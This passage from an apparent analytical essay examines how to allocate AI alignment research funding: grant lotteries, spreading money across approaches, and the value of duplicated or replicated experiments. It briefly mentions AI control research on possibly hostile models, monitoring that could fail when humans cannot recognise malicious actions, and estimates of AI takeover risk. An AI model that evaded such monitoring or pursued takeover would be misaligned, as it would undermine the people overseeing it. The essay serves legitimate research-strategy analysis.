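The funder can't see how good an idea is (v), so it relies on proposals. Proposals are informative only because they take effort to write. A strong proposal takes less effort when the idea is good, so researchers with better ideas submit stronger ones.

If the panel judges proposals perfectly, only researchers whose ideas are above some cut-off apply, and each writes a proposal just strong enough that people with worse ideas won't try to match it. For the researcher exactly at the cut-off, the research they give up to write the proposal is worth as much as the grant. When the funder supports a smaller share of projects, the cut-off rises and everyone who applies has to write a stronger proposal.

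In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1, poor ideas are the most common, and k is one third. With a perfect panel, their formulas give these averages per grant:

| Share of researchers funded | Value of the project | Research lost to writing | Net gain | Net gain with a private reward of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
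| 7.5% (the Alignment Project's rate) | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.10 |

Where the net gain is negative, science would be better off if the funder gave the money to researchers at random. Gross and Bergstrom did not base their values on data, so the exact figures mean little. They also show, more generally, that the net gain must eventually fall as the funder becomes more selective.

A partial lottery lowers the bar for funding. If 45% of researchers qualify for the draw and a third of those win, the funder still supports 15% overall, but the averages per grant are those in the 45% row. The funded projects get worse, falling from 0.81 to 0.66, but researchers save more than that in time, so the net gain rises from 0.18 to 0.28. An alignment funder has good reason to count this time, because many applicants would otherwise spend it on alignment research.

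This model may not hold when AI agents can write proposals. If an agent can draft one in an hour, researchers lose less time, but a strong proposal may no longer indicate a good idea. Gross and Bergstrom's other suggestion, funding people for their past successes, would depend less on proposals.

### What happened when funders tried it

New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The 95% intervals were 0.67 to 1.39 for papers and 0.79 to 1.43 for citations, so the grants may have helped a good deal or not at all.

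Supporters of lotteries had expected the study to find a clearer result. In *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) strongly suspected that researchers without funding would produce less. Some unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere. The study compares having a grant with not having one, so it doesn't show whether a lottery picks worse projects than a panel.

The British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery since 2022. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, and around 60% passed the threshold, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The Academy has extended the trial to 2028.

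Before the change, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applicants and 11% of winners. Afterwards they made up 19% of applicants and 17% of winners. The gap stayed at two percentage points, so the winners became more diverse mainly because the applicants did. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships, which helps rule out trends that affected all three. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

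Austria's science fund, the FWF, uses a lottery to support research that may well fail. Since 2019, its 1000 Ideas programme has offered grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. The FWF's board screens anonymous applications, an international jury decides which ones are good enough to fund, and a draw picks the winners. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Technopolis. Applicants' past citations mattered less than in the FWF's ordinary grants, and novel and interdisciplinary work did better. Projects' later citations also varied more. About a quarter of the winners said they had missed their original aims, but most had no trouble publishing.

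The draw can't have favoured novel work, because it doesn't depend on a proposal's content. The difference could come from the people who applied, the anonymous screening, the jury's instructions or the absence of a final ranking, where panels might mark down risky ideas. 1000 Ideas differs from ordinary grants in all these ways, so the evaluation can't isolate the effect of each.

The Swiss scheme uses chance more sparingly. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes how the foundation estimates each proposal's rank, with a range that reflects the uncertainty. Suppose it has 100 proposals and money for 30. A proposal with a likely rank between 5 and 20 gets a grant, and one between 50 and 70 is rejected. One between 22 and 45 enters the lottery because its range includes the funding line. When reviewers agree more closely,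 the ranges are narrower and fewer proposals enter the lottery.

Newer schemes have tried lotteries at other stages and for larger grants. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) studied Freiraum, the German teaching scheme, which had €50 million to award in 2024. Freiraum received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew lots to choose 500 for full proposals, and funded 152 projects. Luebber and colleagues estimated that applications, review and administration cost €4.19 million, compared with €13.13 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. Women's share of the winners rose from 38% to 47%, but the earlier figure comes from a year when the scheme accepted proposals first come, first served.

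Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation has introduced a partial lottery for grants of $500,000 and $800,000, according to a Q&A in *The Scientist* with one of the foundation's senior vice presidents. Both amounts are within the range of grants that the Alignment Project awarded.

### How much information a lottery wastes

Reviewers sometimes know that one proposal is better than another, but a lottery can still fund the weaker one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a rule called "ex post validity", under which a funder should not support a proposal while rejecting a clearly better one. A draw among all proposals above a threshold can break this rule. The Swiss method mostly avoids the problem because every proposal in the draw has a range that includes the funding line, so any two ranges overlap.

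The loss depends on how well scores predict success and how many proposals enter the draw. Suppose a funder has 60 grants for 800 proposals, and scores and outcomes follow bell curves. The table gives the average gain over a full lottery, in standard deviations, for two correlations between scores and outcomes. The lower correlation is a guess for conceptual work, and the higher is what Opus 5.5 achieved on changes to machine-learning programs.

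| How the funder chooses 60 projects | Gain at a correlation of 0.15 | Gain at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 60 highest scores | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Takes the top 30 and draws 30 from the next 90 | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| Draws 60 from the top 120 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| Draws 200 to write proposals, then takes the best 60 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Draws 60 from the top 480 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Limiting the lottery to strong proposals sacrifices little value, even when forecasts are good. But if about 60% of applicants qualify for the draw, as at the British Academy, the lottery loses about two-thirds of the benefit that choosing by score could provide.

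The pre-lottery loses 0.11 standard deviations at the lower correlation, but it spares 600 teams from writing a full proposal. If alignment applications take as long as Freiraum's, that saves about 34,600 hours after allowing for the short first stage, worth $5.2 million at $150 an hour. If alignment results are as lopsided as NIH citations, 0.11 standard deviations is about a fifth of an average project's value, or nearly £6 million in a round the size of the Alignment Project's. These estimates are too rough to show whether the saving exceeds the loss for conceptual work. For projects whose results AI models can forecast well, the loss is clearly larger than the saving.

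### More applications and mixed feelings

If a lottery attracts more applicants, the extra applications can take up the time it was meant to save. With 1,100 applications instead of 600, British Academy applicants save time overall only if each application takes less than 55% as long as before. Each applicant's chance of a grant also falls unless the budget grows.

Researchers are divided about leaving grants to chance. Roumbanis (2019), who favours lotteries, cites a survey in which 78% of 4,700 experienced reviewers thought peer review was the best way to allocate grants. In a survey of Freiraum's applicants, 49.6% preferred the lottery and 47.8% the usual method. Respondents liked the lottery's lower workload, but most thought the usual method was fairer and would fund better projects. Only about 16% of applicants responded, so they may not represent the rest.

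In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram describe a small trial at the University of Leeds. Reviewers rejected 14 of 26 new applications and approved six outright. The other six entered a draw for the one remaining grant. Three of the 12 applicants who answered a survey said the lottery had put them off, and one disliked the thought of losing to a proposal with a lower score.

A reviewer at Leeds knew that passing more applications into the draw would lower the others' chances. A partisan reviewer could exploit this by rejecting good applications that compete with the ones they favour. The university had also planned to repeat the draw if the result favoured a privileged group. Even if the motive is good, a funder that can reject a result it dislikes no longer gives every entrant the same chance. CoARA recommends publishing the method of the draw and starting with small grants.

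### Why trials haven't settled the question of quality

None of these schemes shows whether projects chosen by lottery turn out worse than projects chosen by a panel. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked out what it would take to test this at a hypothetical British health funder that assigns proposals at random to a lottery or to its usual panel. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need 264 funded projects, or 1,320 applications if one in five is funded. A funder with 180 suitable applications a year would need 7.3 years to award the grants, and the final results would arrive around year 17.

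The real difference may be much smaller than 0.4. At a correlation of 0.15, taking the top scores beats a draw from the top 480 by 0.19 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take about 1,200 grants, 600 in each group, which is twenty times as many as the Alignment Project funded in its first round. Researchers would also have to agree on how to measure quality, and Faherty (2026) argues in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that science has no widely accepted, rigorous way to measure it.

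Stafford and colleagues suggest "shadow experiments" for questions that don't depend on a project's results. A funder chooses winners as usual, then simulates thousands of lottery draws from the same pool of applicants to see who would have won. The simulations can show how a lottery would change the mix of winners, but not what researchers would have discovered in the projects that weren't funded.

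### What is left to draw lots for

Small experiments are already past the Szilard point, because a 40-hour agent run costs less than three expert reviews. A funder with enough money should therefore run every safe proposal. If it can afford only half of them, it can screen them for danger and choose among the safe ones by lottery, since ranking them would cost more than running the other half.

**Large blocks of compute.** A lab may have one block of chips that a dozen teams each need in full. Saving on review is a poor reason to award it by lottery. If the block is worth $1 million, sixteen reviews for each team would cost about $86,000, or 9% of its value. The UK innovation foundation Nesta says grant lotteries are most attractive when evaluation is expensive compared with the award, and it mentions doubts about using lotteries for large research infrastructure. The teams could run cheap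 experiments first, and the lab could then draw lots between any teams that still looked equally good.

**Access to unreleased models.** OpenAI chose four outside organisations to examine its models on its premises. Security and staff time limit the number of such places, so more money may not create many more. A lab that picks its own examiners has a reason to prefer lenient ones. An outside body could decide which groups are competent and trustworthy, then allocate places among them by lottery. That would make it harder for the lab to avoid its critics, though it might also leave out the most skilled group. Reserving some places for groups with particular expertise would reduce that risk.

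If agents run 800 experiments and experts closely read only the 100 with the best scores, nobody learns what the other 700 contained. Experts could also read a random sample of 30 from those 700. If they find nothing valuable, up to about 9.5% of the 700, or 67 results, could still be valuable at the 95% confidence level. Conferences can also allocate attention by lottery. USENIX Security assigned its long talks in 2025 at random among accepted papers, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*.

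### How a funder can test its own judgement

Ordinary grant records don't show whether funded projects did well because reviewers chose well or because of the money. Awarding grants by lottery makes it possible to separate the two, because the winning and losing proposals differ only by chance. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, traces the idea to a 1998 article in *The Lancet*, which proposed awarding grants by chance and reviewing the resulting science a few years later.

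Comparing winners with losers, as Barnett and colleagues did in New Zealand, measures the effect of the money. To measure its reviewers' judgement, a funder has to compare the projects they chose with projects drawn at random from the same pool. A scheme at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation allows this comparison. According to Physics World, staff preselect 120 to 140 projects, a jury picks 15 to 20 of them, and another 15 to 20 are drawn by lottery. Both groups get money, so any consistent difference between them should come from the jury's choices.

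One round would be enough to detect a jury's skill only if the jury were very skilled. With 20 projects in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.6 standard deviations. A jury whose judgements had a correlation of 0.5 with success should beat the lottery by about 0.9 standard deviations, but a jury with a correlation of 0.15 should beat it by less than 0.3. It would take around ten rounds to distinguish the weaker jury from one with no skill.

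An alignment funder that makes 60 grants a year could award 50 by score and draw the other 10 by lottery from the remaining proposals in the top 480. If scores and outcomes have a correlation of 0.15, this would lower the average outcome by only 0.03 standard deviations. Ten random grants a year are too few to learn much from, so funders would have to use the same outcome measures and pool their results.

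Where agents can do the research, the same test takes days. A funder that has already scored 800 proposals could draw 200 at random and run them at $880 each, or $176,000 in total. It could then estimate the correlation between scores and results to within about 0.14. Because the draw would include proposals that reviewers disliked, it would also show how often they reject good ideas, which the NIH data could not. If the reviewers couldn't predict the results of these experiments, the funder could spend the review money on more runs instead.

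A funder would learn little from the 200 runs about how well the same reviewers judge conceptual work, and would still need the slower comparison for that. In both cases, the people who rate the results shouldn't know which projects came from the draw. Stafford also wants funders to declare their main outcome measure in advance and commit to publishing the result, even if the lottery does as well as their experts.

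## Spreading money across different approaches

Scoring proposals one by one, or choosing them by lottery, ignores how the funded projects fit together. If fifty of a funder's sixty grants go to versions of one method, the funder will learn a lot about that method but may have nothing to turn to if it fails. The best portfolio can leave out some highly rated projects and include lower-rated ones that use different methods.

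### Why a community should divide its effort

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Each chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them. But only model building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

Each chemist chose sensibly, but someone assigning chemists to methods would have put some of them on model building. Kitcher sees the same pattern in the history of geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if du Toit's own choice was irrational.

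Suppose a funder has ten teams and two approaches, A and B. With n teams, their chances of success are

A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

With unlimited effort, approach A would have a 60% chance of working and approach B a 30% chance. Each extra team on an approach halves the gap between its current chance and that limit. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), where A and B are their current chances.

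| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.30 |

Four of the ten teams should work on B, even though A is twice as promising. If all ten worked on A, the tenth team would raise the chance of success by only 0.0006, whereas moving it to B would add about 0.06, a hundred times as much.

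Kitcher gives a general formula for N workers and two methods with chances p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) and p₂(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly a method responds to effort. The best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In the example, this gives 5.5 teams. He assumed the two methods never both succeed, which simplifies the algebra and barely changes the answer here.

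Dividing the teams can also be a mistake. Kitcher considers methods that make little progress until they have a critical mass of workers. Suppose A and B each need all ten teams to reach their full chance of success, and their progress follows his S-shaped curve. Putting everyone on A still gives 0.60, but a split of six and four gives only 0.45 because neither group is large enough.

### When approaches fail together

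The gain from splitting the teams also depends on the approaches having different weaknesses. Suppose A and B both assume that a model's behaviour in tests shows how it will behave in use. The assumption has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, A works given enough effort, and B works half the time. Each approach looks exactly as promising as before, but B can now succeed only where A could succeed too. With n teams on A and m on B, the chance that at least one works is

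0.6 × [1 − 0.5ⁿ × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ᵐ))]

All ten teams on A give 0.599, and six and four give 0.595. The whole gain has vanished.

Funders rarely know whether two approaches share a hidden weakness. A funder that thinks both cases equally likely should expect about 0.65 from the split, which still beats 0.60. It should split the teams unless it is at least 96% sure that the weakness is shared. Splitting loses so little because A needs far fewer than ten teams. If the approaches needed a critical mass of teams, a wrong guess would lose much more.

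### Competition and early agreement

Researchers also choose their own projects, and many of them want to be first. Kitcher argues that this can help, because a scientist competing for a prize may prefer a less promising method that few others are using. In the example, suppose that each approach is equally likely to win the prize when both succeed, and that each team on the winning approach is equally likely to receive it. The teams would settle at eight on A and two on B, for a 0.69 chance of success. That is much better than ten on A, but A still has too many teams.

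The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin explained the crowding in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987). A researcher who tries something different helps mostly when everyone else fails, and some of that benefit goes to other people. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, using the same method, which has a 50% chance of working for both and otherwise works for neither. They would split the prize, so each expects 25. If one lab switched to an unrelated method with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one lab succeeds would rise from 50% to 65%. But the switching lab's expected prize would fall to 22.5, so it has no incentive to switch. Its rival's expected prize would rise to 42.5, because the rival would no longer have to share every win.

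These results assume that researchers know what others are working on and how likely each method is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg, on a project page also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's model and a similar one changes how the scientists in them behave. So a funder shouldn't count on competition to produce a good spread of approaches.

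Sharing results quickly can also reduce the variety of approaches being tried. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist tests whichever method they think is better and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone sees all the results, a few unlucky early ones can persuade the whole group to abandon the better method, and since nobody tests it again, they never discover the mistake. Groups with fewer contacts or more stubborn members take longer to agree but are more often right. Groups that are both isolated and stubborn may not agree in any reasonable time.

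Other philosophers later ran simulations and found that this benefit appears mainly when it is hard to tell which method is better. That may be true of much alignment research, but it isn't true of a benchmark on which one method scores 0.97 and another 0.23.

*Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of these models, finds that many of the benefits come from differences between researchers. But being different isn't enough. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue that deliberately avoiding what others have tried need not be the best strategy, although a well-known simulation by Weisberg and Muldoon seemed to favour it. They also identify errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's case for dividing the work.

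### Few large grants or many small ones

A funder that spends its budget on a few large grants can't support many approaches. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviews 92 papers on whether to give a few large grants or many small ones. Most of the arguments in those papers favoured spreading money more widely. Many of the empirical studies also found that returns per dollar stayed the same or fell as grants got larger.

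Most such studies count papers and citations, and they compare researchers who already differ in ability and field. They are better evidence that funding an established group has diminishing returns than that a field should have no large groups. Small grants also take more staff time per dollar, which matters when so few people make AI safety grants.

Alignment funders have tried both spreading money across many small grants and making much larger ones. ARIA, a British government research agency, supports 15 "opportunity seeds" through its *Mathematics for Safe AI* programme, at up to £500,000 each and £7.5 million in total. The projects use different mathematical methods to verify, understand or control AI systems, from checking hardware to getting a model to reveal what it knows. Coefficient Giving has been making bigger grants and encouraging its strongest grantees to spend more on compute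 and salaries. Its $160 million grant to Resolution is many times the total for ARIA's seeds.

A large grant makes sense if an approach needs many researchers to make progress. Kitcher points out that one scientist who leaves a popular method may achieve nothing alone, while a lab director who brings a whole team can make the alternative viable. Funding a new organisation has a similar effect. If Resolution pursues several unrelated ideas, its grant may also be less concentrated than it looks.

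### Hits-based giving

Coefficient has long described its philosophy as "hits-based giving". In a 2016 essay of that name, Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, argued that a funder should accept that most of its grants may fail, because a few enormous successes can make up for the rest. He also argued against insisting on strong evidence or expert agreement, since ideas that already have both are less likely to be neglected.

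Hits-based giving and the division of labour both favour long shots, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects. The first two each have a 10% chance of a breakthrough but rely on the same assumption, so they succeed or fail together. The third is unrelated and has a 7% chance. A funder who picks the most promising projects one at a time will choose the first two, which together have a 10% chance of producing any breakthrough. Replacing one of them with the third raises that chance to 16.3%.

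The related projects are still the better choice if a second breakthrough is worth as much as the first, because they produce 0.20 breakthroughs on average, compared with 0.17. A second breakthrough may be worth as much when the projects are vaccines for two different diseases. That is less plausible when they are two ways to align the same AI model, because the second method adds little once the first one works. Alignment funders should therefore care more about overlap than hits-based funders of medicine do.

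### What alignment researchers work on

Arb Research, a consultancy, published its third annual review of technical AI safety in 2025. It sorts the field into research agendas and estimates how many full-time staff work on several of them. It also records whether each agenda is meant for a world where alignment is of average difficulty, or for a pessimistic or worst case. These are some of the larger and smaller agendas:

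| Agenda | What researchers do | Full-time staff | Difficulty it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models until their output looks right | Over 500 | Average |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers in use | Over 100 | Average |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 | Worst case |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 | Worst case |
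| Heuristic explanations | Predict a model's behaviour from a mathematical account of how it works | 1–10 | Worst case |
| Brain-like AI safety | Study how human brains produce social instincts | 1–5 | Worst case |

The eight theoretical agendas with headcount estimates have between 14 and 73 people in total. These numbers are rough because Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and say they mostly captured work that already fits into a paper.

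More than 500 people work on iterative alignment, which isn't necessarily too many, since their work goes into products that people use now. But according to the review, much of this work relies on the same assumptions, such as that models don't develop hidden aims during training, and that training for good behaviour also removes bad behaviour nobody thought to test for. If one of these assumptions is false, many separate projects could fail at once.

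Christiano (2026), who had just returned as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on heuristic explanations, makes a similar point about the field's newer methods in *Returning to ARC*. He considers attempts to shape what models learn promising bets, but "very correlated with one another", because very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. Ways of monitoring and restraining models could also fail together once people can no longer recognise a malicious action even when an AI points it out.

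Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. If that chance is 25%, no number of extra projects using those methods can raise the chance of success above 75%. Adding an unrelated approach with a 10% chance of working would raise that maximum to 77.5%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. Because ARC might succeed where existing methods fail, he thinks the next few years of its work could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

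He was recruiting for ARC at the time, but he concedes that there is a good argument against joining, which is that existing methods may be good enough in principle and AI could still take over because developers apply them badly. In that case, more work on ordinary methods would help, and ARC's theory might not. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that the field has many methods to diversify across, since most of what labs do looks like ordinary training on rewards. If the commenter is right, there are fewer distinct approaches to fund than a list of research agendas suggests.

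The projects offered to new researchers give some idea of what the field will work on next. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects from four training programmes, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and sorted them by theme. He treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. SPAR alone listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One of them, on detecting deception inside a model, is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Adding up labels would count this project three times, although it is a single idea that will either work or fail.

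Correcting an imbalance between research directions through funding can be slow. *A genealogy of AI safety* follows 18 directions through 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 and finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide, and that one tends to follow the other by years.

### An argument about ambition

Braun, who works on interpretability, wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* in May 2026 that he wished the typical AI safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems. He thanked people who had pursued ambitious ideas that failed, and argued that jobs and funding both discourage such work.

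Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, agreed about jobs but not about funding. He was glad ARC had tried its approach, but he thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people working on it could have done something more useful. He also thought its ambitious mood had made the research worse. He wished people had turned to practical uses earlier or been more careful about claiming progress, and he found the community too ready to believe in new ambitious directions.

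In reply, Braun defined ambitious work as research on fundamental problems whose solutions could greatly improve people's ability to control or guide AI. His examples were some interpretability research, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations (the mathematics of goals and decisions) and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. He argued that such proposals are hard for funders to evaluate because they usually lack good short-term milestones. Shlegeris pointed out that Byrnes has funding. Braun agreed, but guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious work at a lab.

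Max Nadeau of Coefficient then said he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. These grants are good evidence that funders don't avoid ambitious research altogether, but they don't show that an ambitious proposal is as likely to be funded as an ordinary one. Another commenter, Adam Shai, thought it reasonable for ambitious work to face a higher bar.

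Braun and Shlegeris could both be right about where people should go next. If hundreds of people already work on interpretability, one more may add much less than a fourth person would add to a direction with three. They still disagree about whether those small directions have any real chance of working, which matters because spreading money to an approach won't help if its chance is close to zero. Shlegeris appreciated that people had tried agent foundations but didn't want to encourage more of it.

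Few people can judge that chance. One participant guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously assess the more obscure proposals, and that they tend to have strong opinions and favourite projects. Braun thought leading interpretability researchers could review far more proposals than funders send them. Some ambitious projects can also produce early evidence of whether they will work. Christiano sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if ARC's current bet is wrong, which would let a funder pay in stages.

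### What cheap experiments change

AI agents act like extra teams, and a funder with more teams should usually spread them more widely. With only two teams, both should work on approach A, which gives a 0.45 chance of success, compared with 0.41 for one team on each approach. With ten teams, the best split is six and four. With thirty, it is sixteen and fourteen, but the chance of success only rises from 0.71 to 0.72, because both approaches have nearly reached their limits. If there is also an independent approach C with at most a 10% chance of success, putting ten teams on each of the three gives 0.75, so with this many teams even an unlikely approach adds more than further work on the first two.

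Agents don't speed up every approach equally. Braun once estimated that better tools could make his research three to five times faster. At the time, he was testing small variations on toy models, with runs that took under an hour and fairly clear measures. After his team moved to real models, with longer runs and less clear measures, he lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times.

Suppose agents can do the work of ten teams on A but can't help with B. Nearly all of the funder's ten human teams should then move to B, even though it is only half as promising. In alignment, that would mean moving people from tasks that can be graded by their outcomes to conceptual work. Researchers who want quick results and funders who want to show progress have a reason to favor the gradable tasks instead.

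Ten agents may also be worth less than ten teams, since copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. The approaches that agents speed up the most all rely on automatic scores, so they could fail together if the scores measure the wrong thing. Funding fifty such projects instead of five would not protect a funder against this shared failure.

Funders should probably also make some grants smaller and others larger. A 40-hour agent run costs $880 and needs no critical mass of researchers, so a funder can try hundreds of unrelated ideas that way. But a theoretical approach with three researchers may need ten to make progress, and a funder that believes in it should fund all ten.

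## When several teams or agents do the same work

Ten researchers on one approach will sometimes do the same thing twice, and so will fifty agents on one benchmark. Whether that wastes money depends on why it happened. People use "duplication" for at least four things:

- Simultaneous discovery, where two teams reach the same result independently.
- A race, where teams suspect that rivals are close and hurry to publish first.
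- Deliberate replication, where someone repeats an experiment to see whether the result holds.
- Unknowing repetition of failed work, where a team tries an idea that others have already dropped, because nobody published the failure.

It isn't always clear which of these has happened. In September 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted AI-assisted proofs about two systems of fluid equations. A day later, OpenAI announced a proof about a third, the Navier–Stokes equations. As Gusev and Bernal Neira recount, Buckmaster says OpenAI began its work after hearing of the pair's progress, while OpenAI says his prompts to its coding agent did not influence it.

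### How often two teams find the same thing

The sociologist Robert Merton thought simultaneous discovery was normal. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once is what needs explaining.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, answered funders who worried about "wasteful duplication". He accepted that duplication may be wasteful for routine problems, which one competent person can solve. For harder problems, nobody knows how many people it takes to make a solution likely, so a funder that allows only one grant per problem may get no solution. A second discovery also helps if the first went unnoticed. Merton wanted funders to look for the point where one more team barely raises the chance of success, such as a tenth team trying the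 same approach.

Most research is less likely to be done by someone else than Merton's claim suggests. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) puts the share of papers with a simultaneous discovery at about 2–3%. If someone else has that chance of publishing an abandoned idea each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years. For an obviously important idea, the yearly chance might be 10%, which would lower the chance that it goes unpublished for twenty years to 12%. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) supports Merton's core argument with data on more than 40 million papers, but finds a long tail of multiple discoveries that his statistical model does not predict.

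A funder should therefore expect accidental duplication mostly on well-known problems. An odd idea that only one person is pursuing may disappear for decades if that person loses funding.

### What races cost

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists lose by coming second. They studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their data in a shared bank that keeps each entry hidden until about the time of publication. This let them find 1,611 races in which teams had independently worked out the shape of the same protein. The losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners', or 44% of the total for both.

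In a survey, 822 structural biologists overestimated both the likelihood and the harm of being scooped. They put the chance of it happening between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%, and expected a scooped paper to lose 59% of its citations.

This fear may explain some careless work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) compared proteins that looked likely to attract many citations with proteins that didn't. Teams finished the promising ones more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that the difficulty of promising proteins doesn't fully explain it. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the experiments, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost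 since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Cheap experiments could make racing worse. In the simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, rewarding whoever finishes first leads scientists to use smaller samples. Higher start-up costs for each study weaken this effect, but AI agents lower those costs. Giving more credit to the team that finishes second also weakens the effect. An alignment funder could do this by promising to keep funding a grantee's work after it is scooped and to treat the result as a replication.

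### When a repeat is worth paying for

Suppose a funder tests 1,000 ideas, of which 10% work. The test passes 80% of the ideas that work (its "power") and 5% of those that don't (its "false-positive rate"). The funder then repeats the test on every idea that passed.

| | Ideas that work | Ideas that don't | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass the first test | 80 | 45 | 64% |
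| Pass both tests | 64 | about 2 | 97% |

For a prior chance p, power w, false-positive rate a and n independent passes, the last column is

share that work = p × wⁿ / (p × wⁿ + (1 − p) × aⁿ)

The repeat run also rejects 16 ideas that work. An idea that passes once and fails once still has a 27% chance of working, so a third run can be worthwhile.

The repeat reduces the number of larger trials the funder pays for from 125 to about 66, but it also reduces the number of working ideas found from 80 to 64. Counting all the runs, it lowers the cost per working idea if a larger trial costs more than about ten times as much as a small run. At $880 for a small run, the break-even point is about $8,500. For a trial costing $11,800, like ByteDance's, the repeat saves only about 6%. The case for repeating is stronger if a false result could lead a lab to rely on a safety method that doesn't work.

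Repeating failed experiments is usually a poor use of runs. An idea that has failed once has a 2.3% chance of working. Retesting all the failed ideas would take about 55 runs for each working idea found, compared with 12.5 runs for new ideas. When teams don't publish their failures, other teams run these repeats without knowing it.

### Why the same model is a poor second opinion

The 97% figure holds only if errors in the two tests are unrelated. If one agent makes a new method look good by comparing it with a badly tuned old one, a second copy of the same model may set up the same unfair comparison, and the new method will pass again.

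| Share of false positives that a repeat by the same model reproduces | Chance that an idea works after passing twice |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 64% |

In the last row, the second pass has added nothing, and the funder has still lost the 16 working ideas that failed the repeat.

Nobody has measured this share for alignment experiments, but models do make many of the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes. If errors were equally correlated between every pair of judges, that correlation would be about 0.44. In their own research, Gusev and Bernal Neira had one company's model check work by another company's model, which they say reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

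Funders should also ask what changes when an experiment is repeated. Running the same code with a new random seed shows only whether the first result was luck. Having another agent rewrite the code from a description of the method may also expose a programming error. A different model or a human is more likely to question the comparison itself.

### How often AI models repeat ideas

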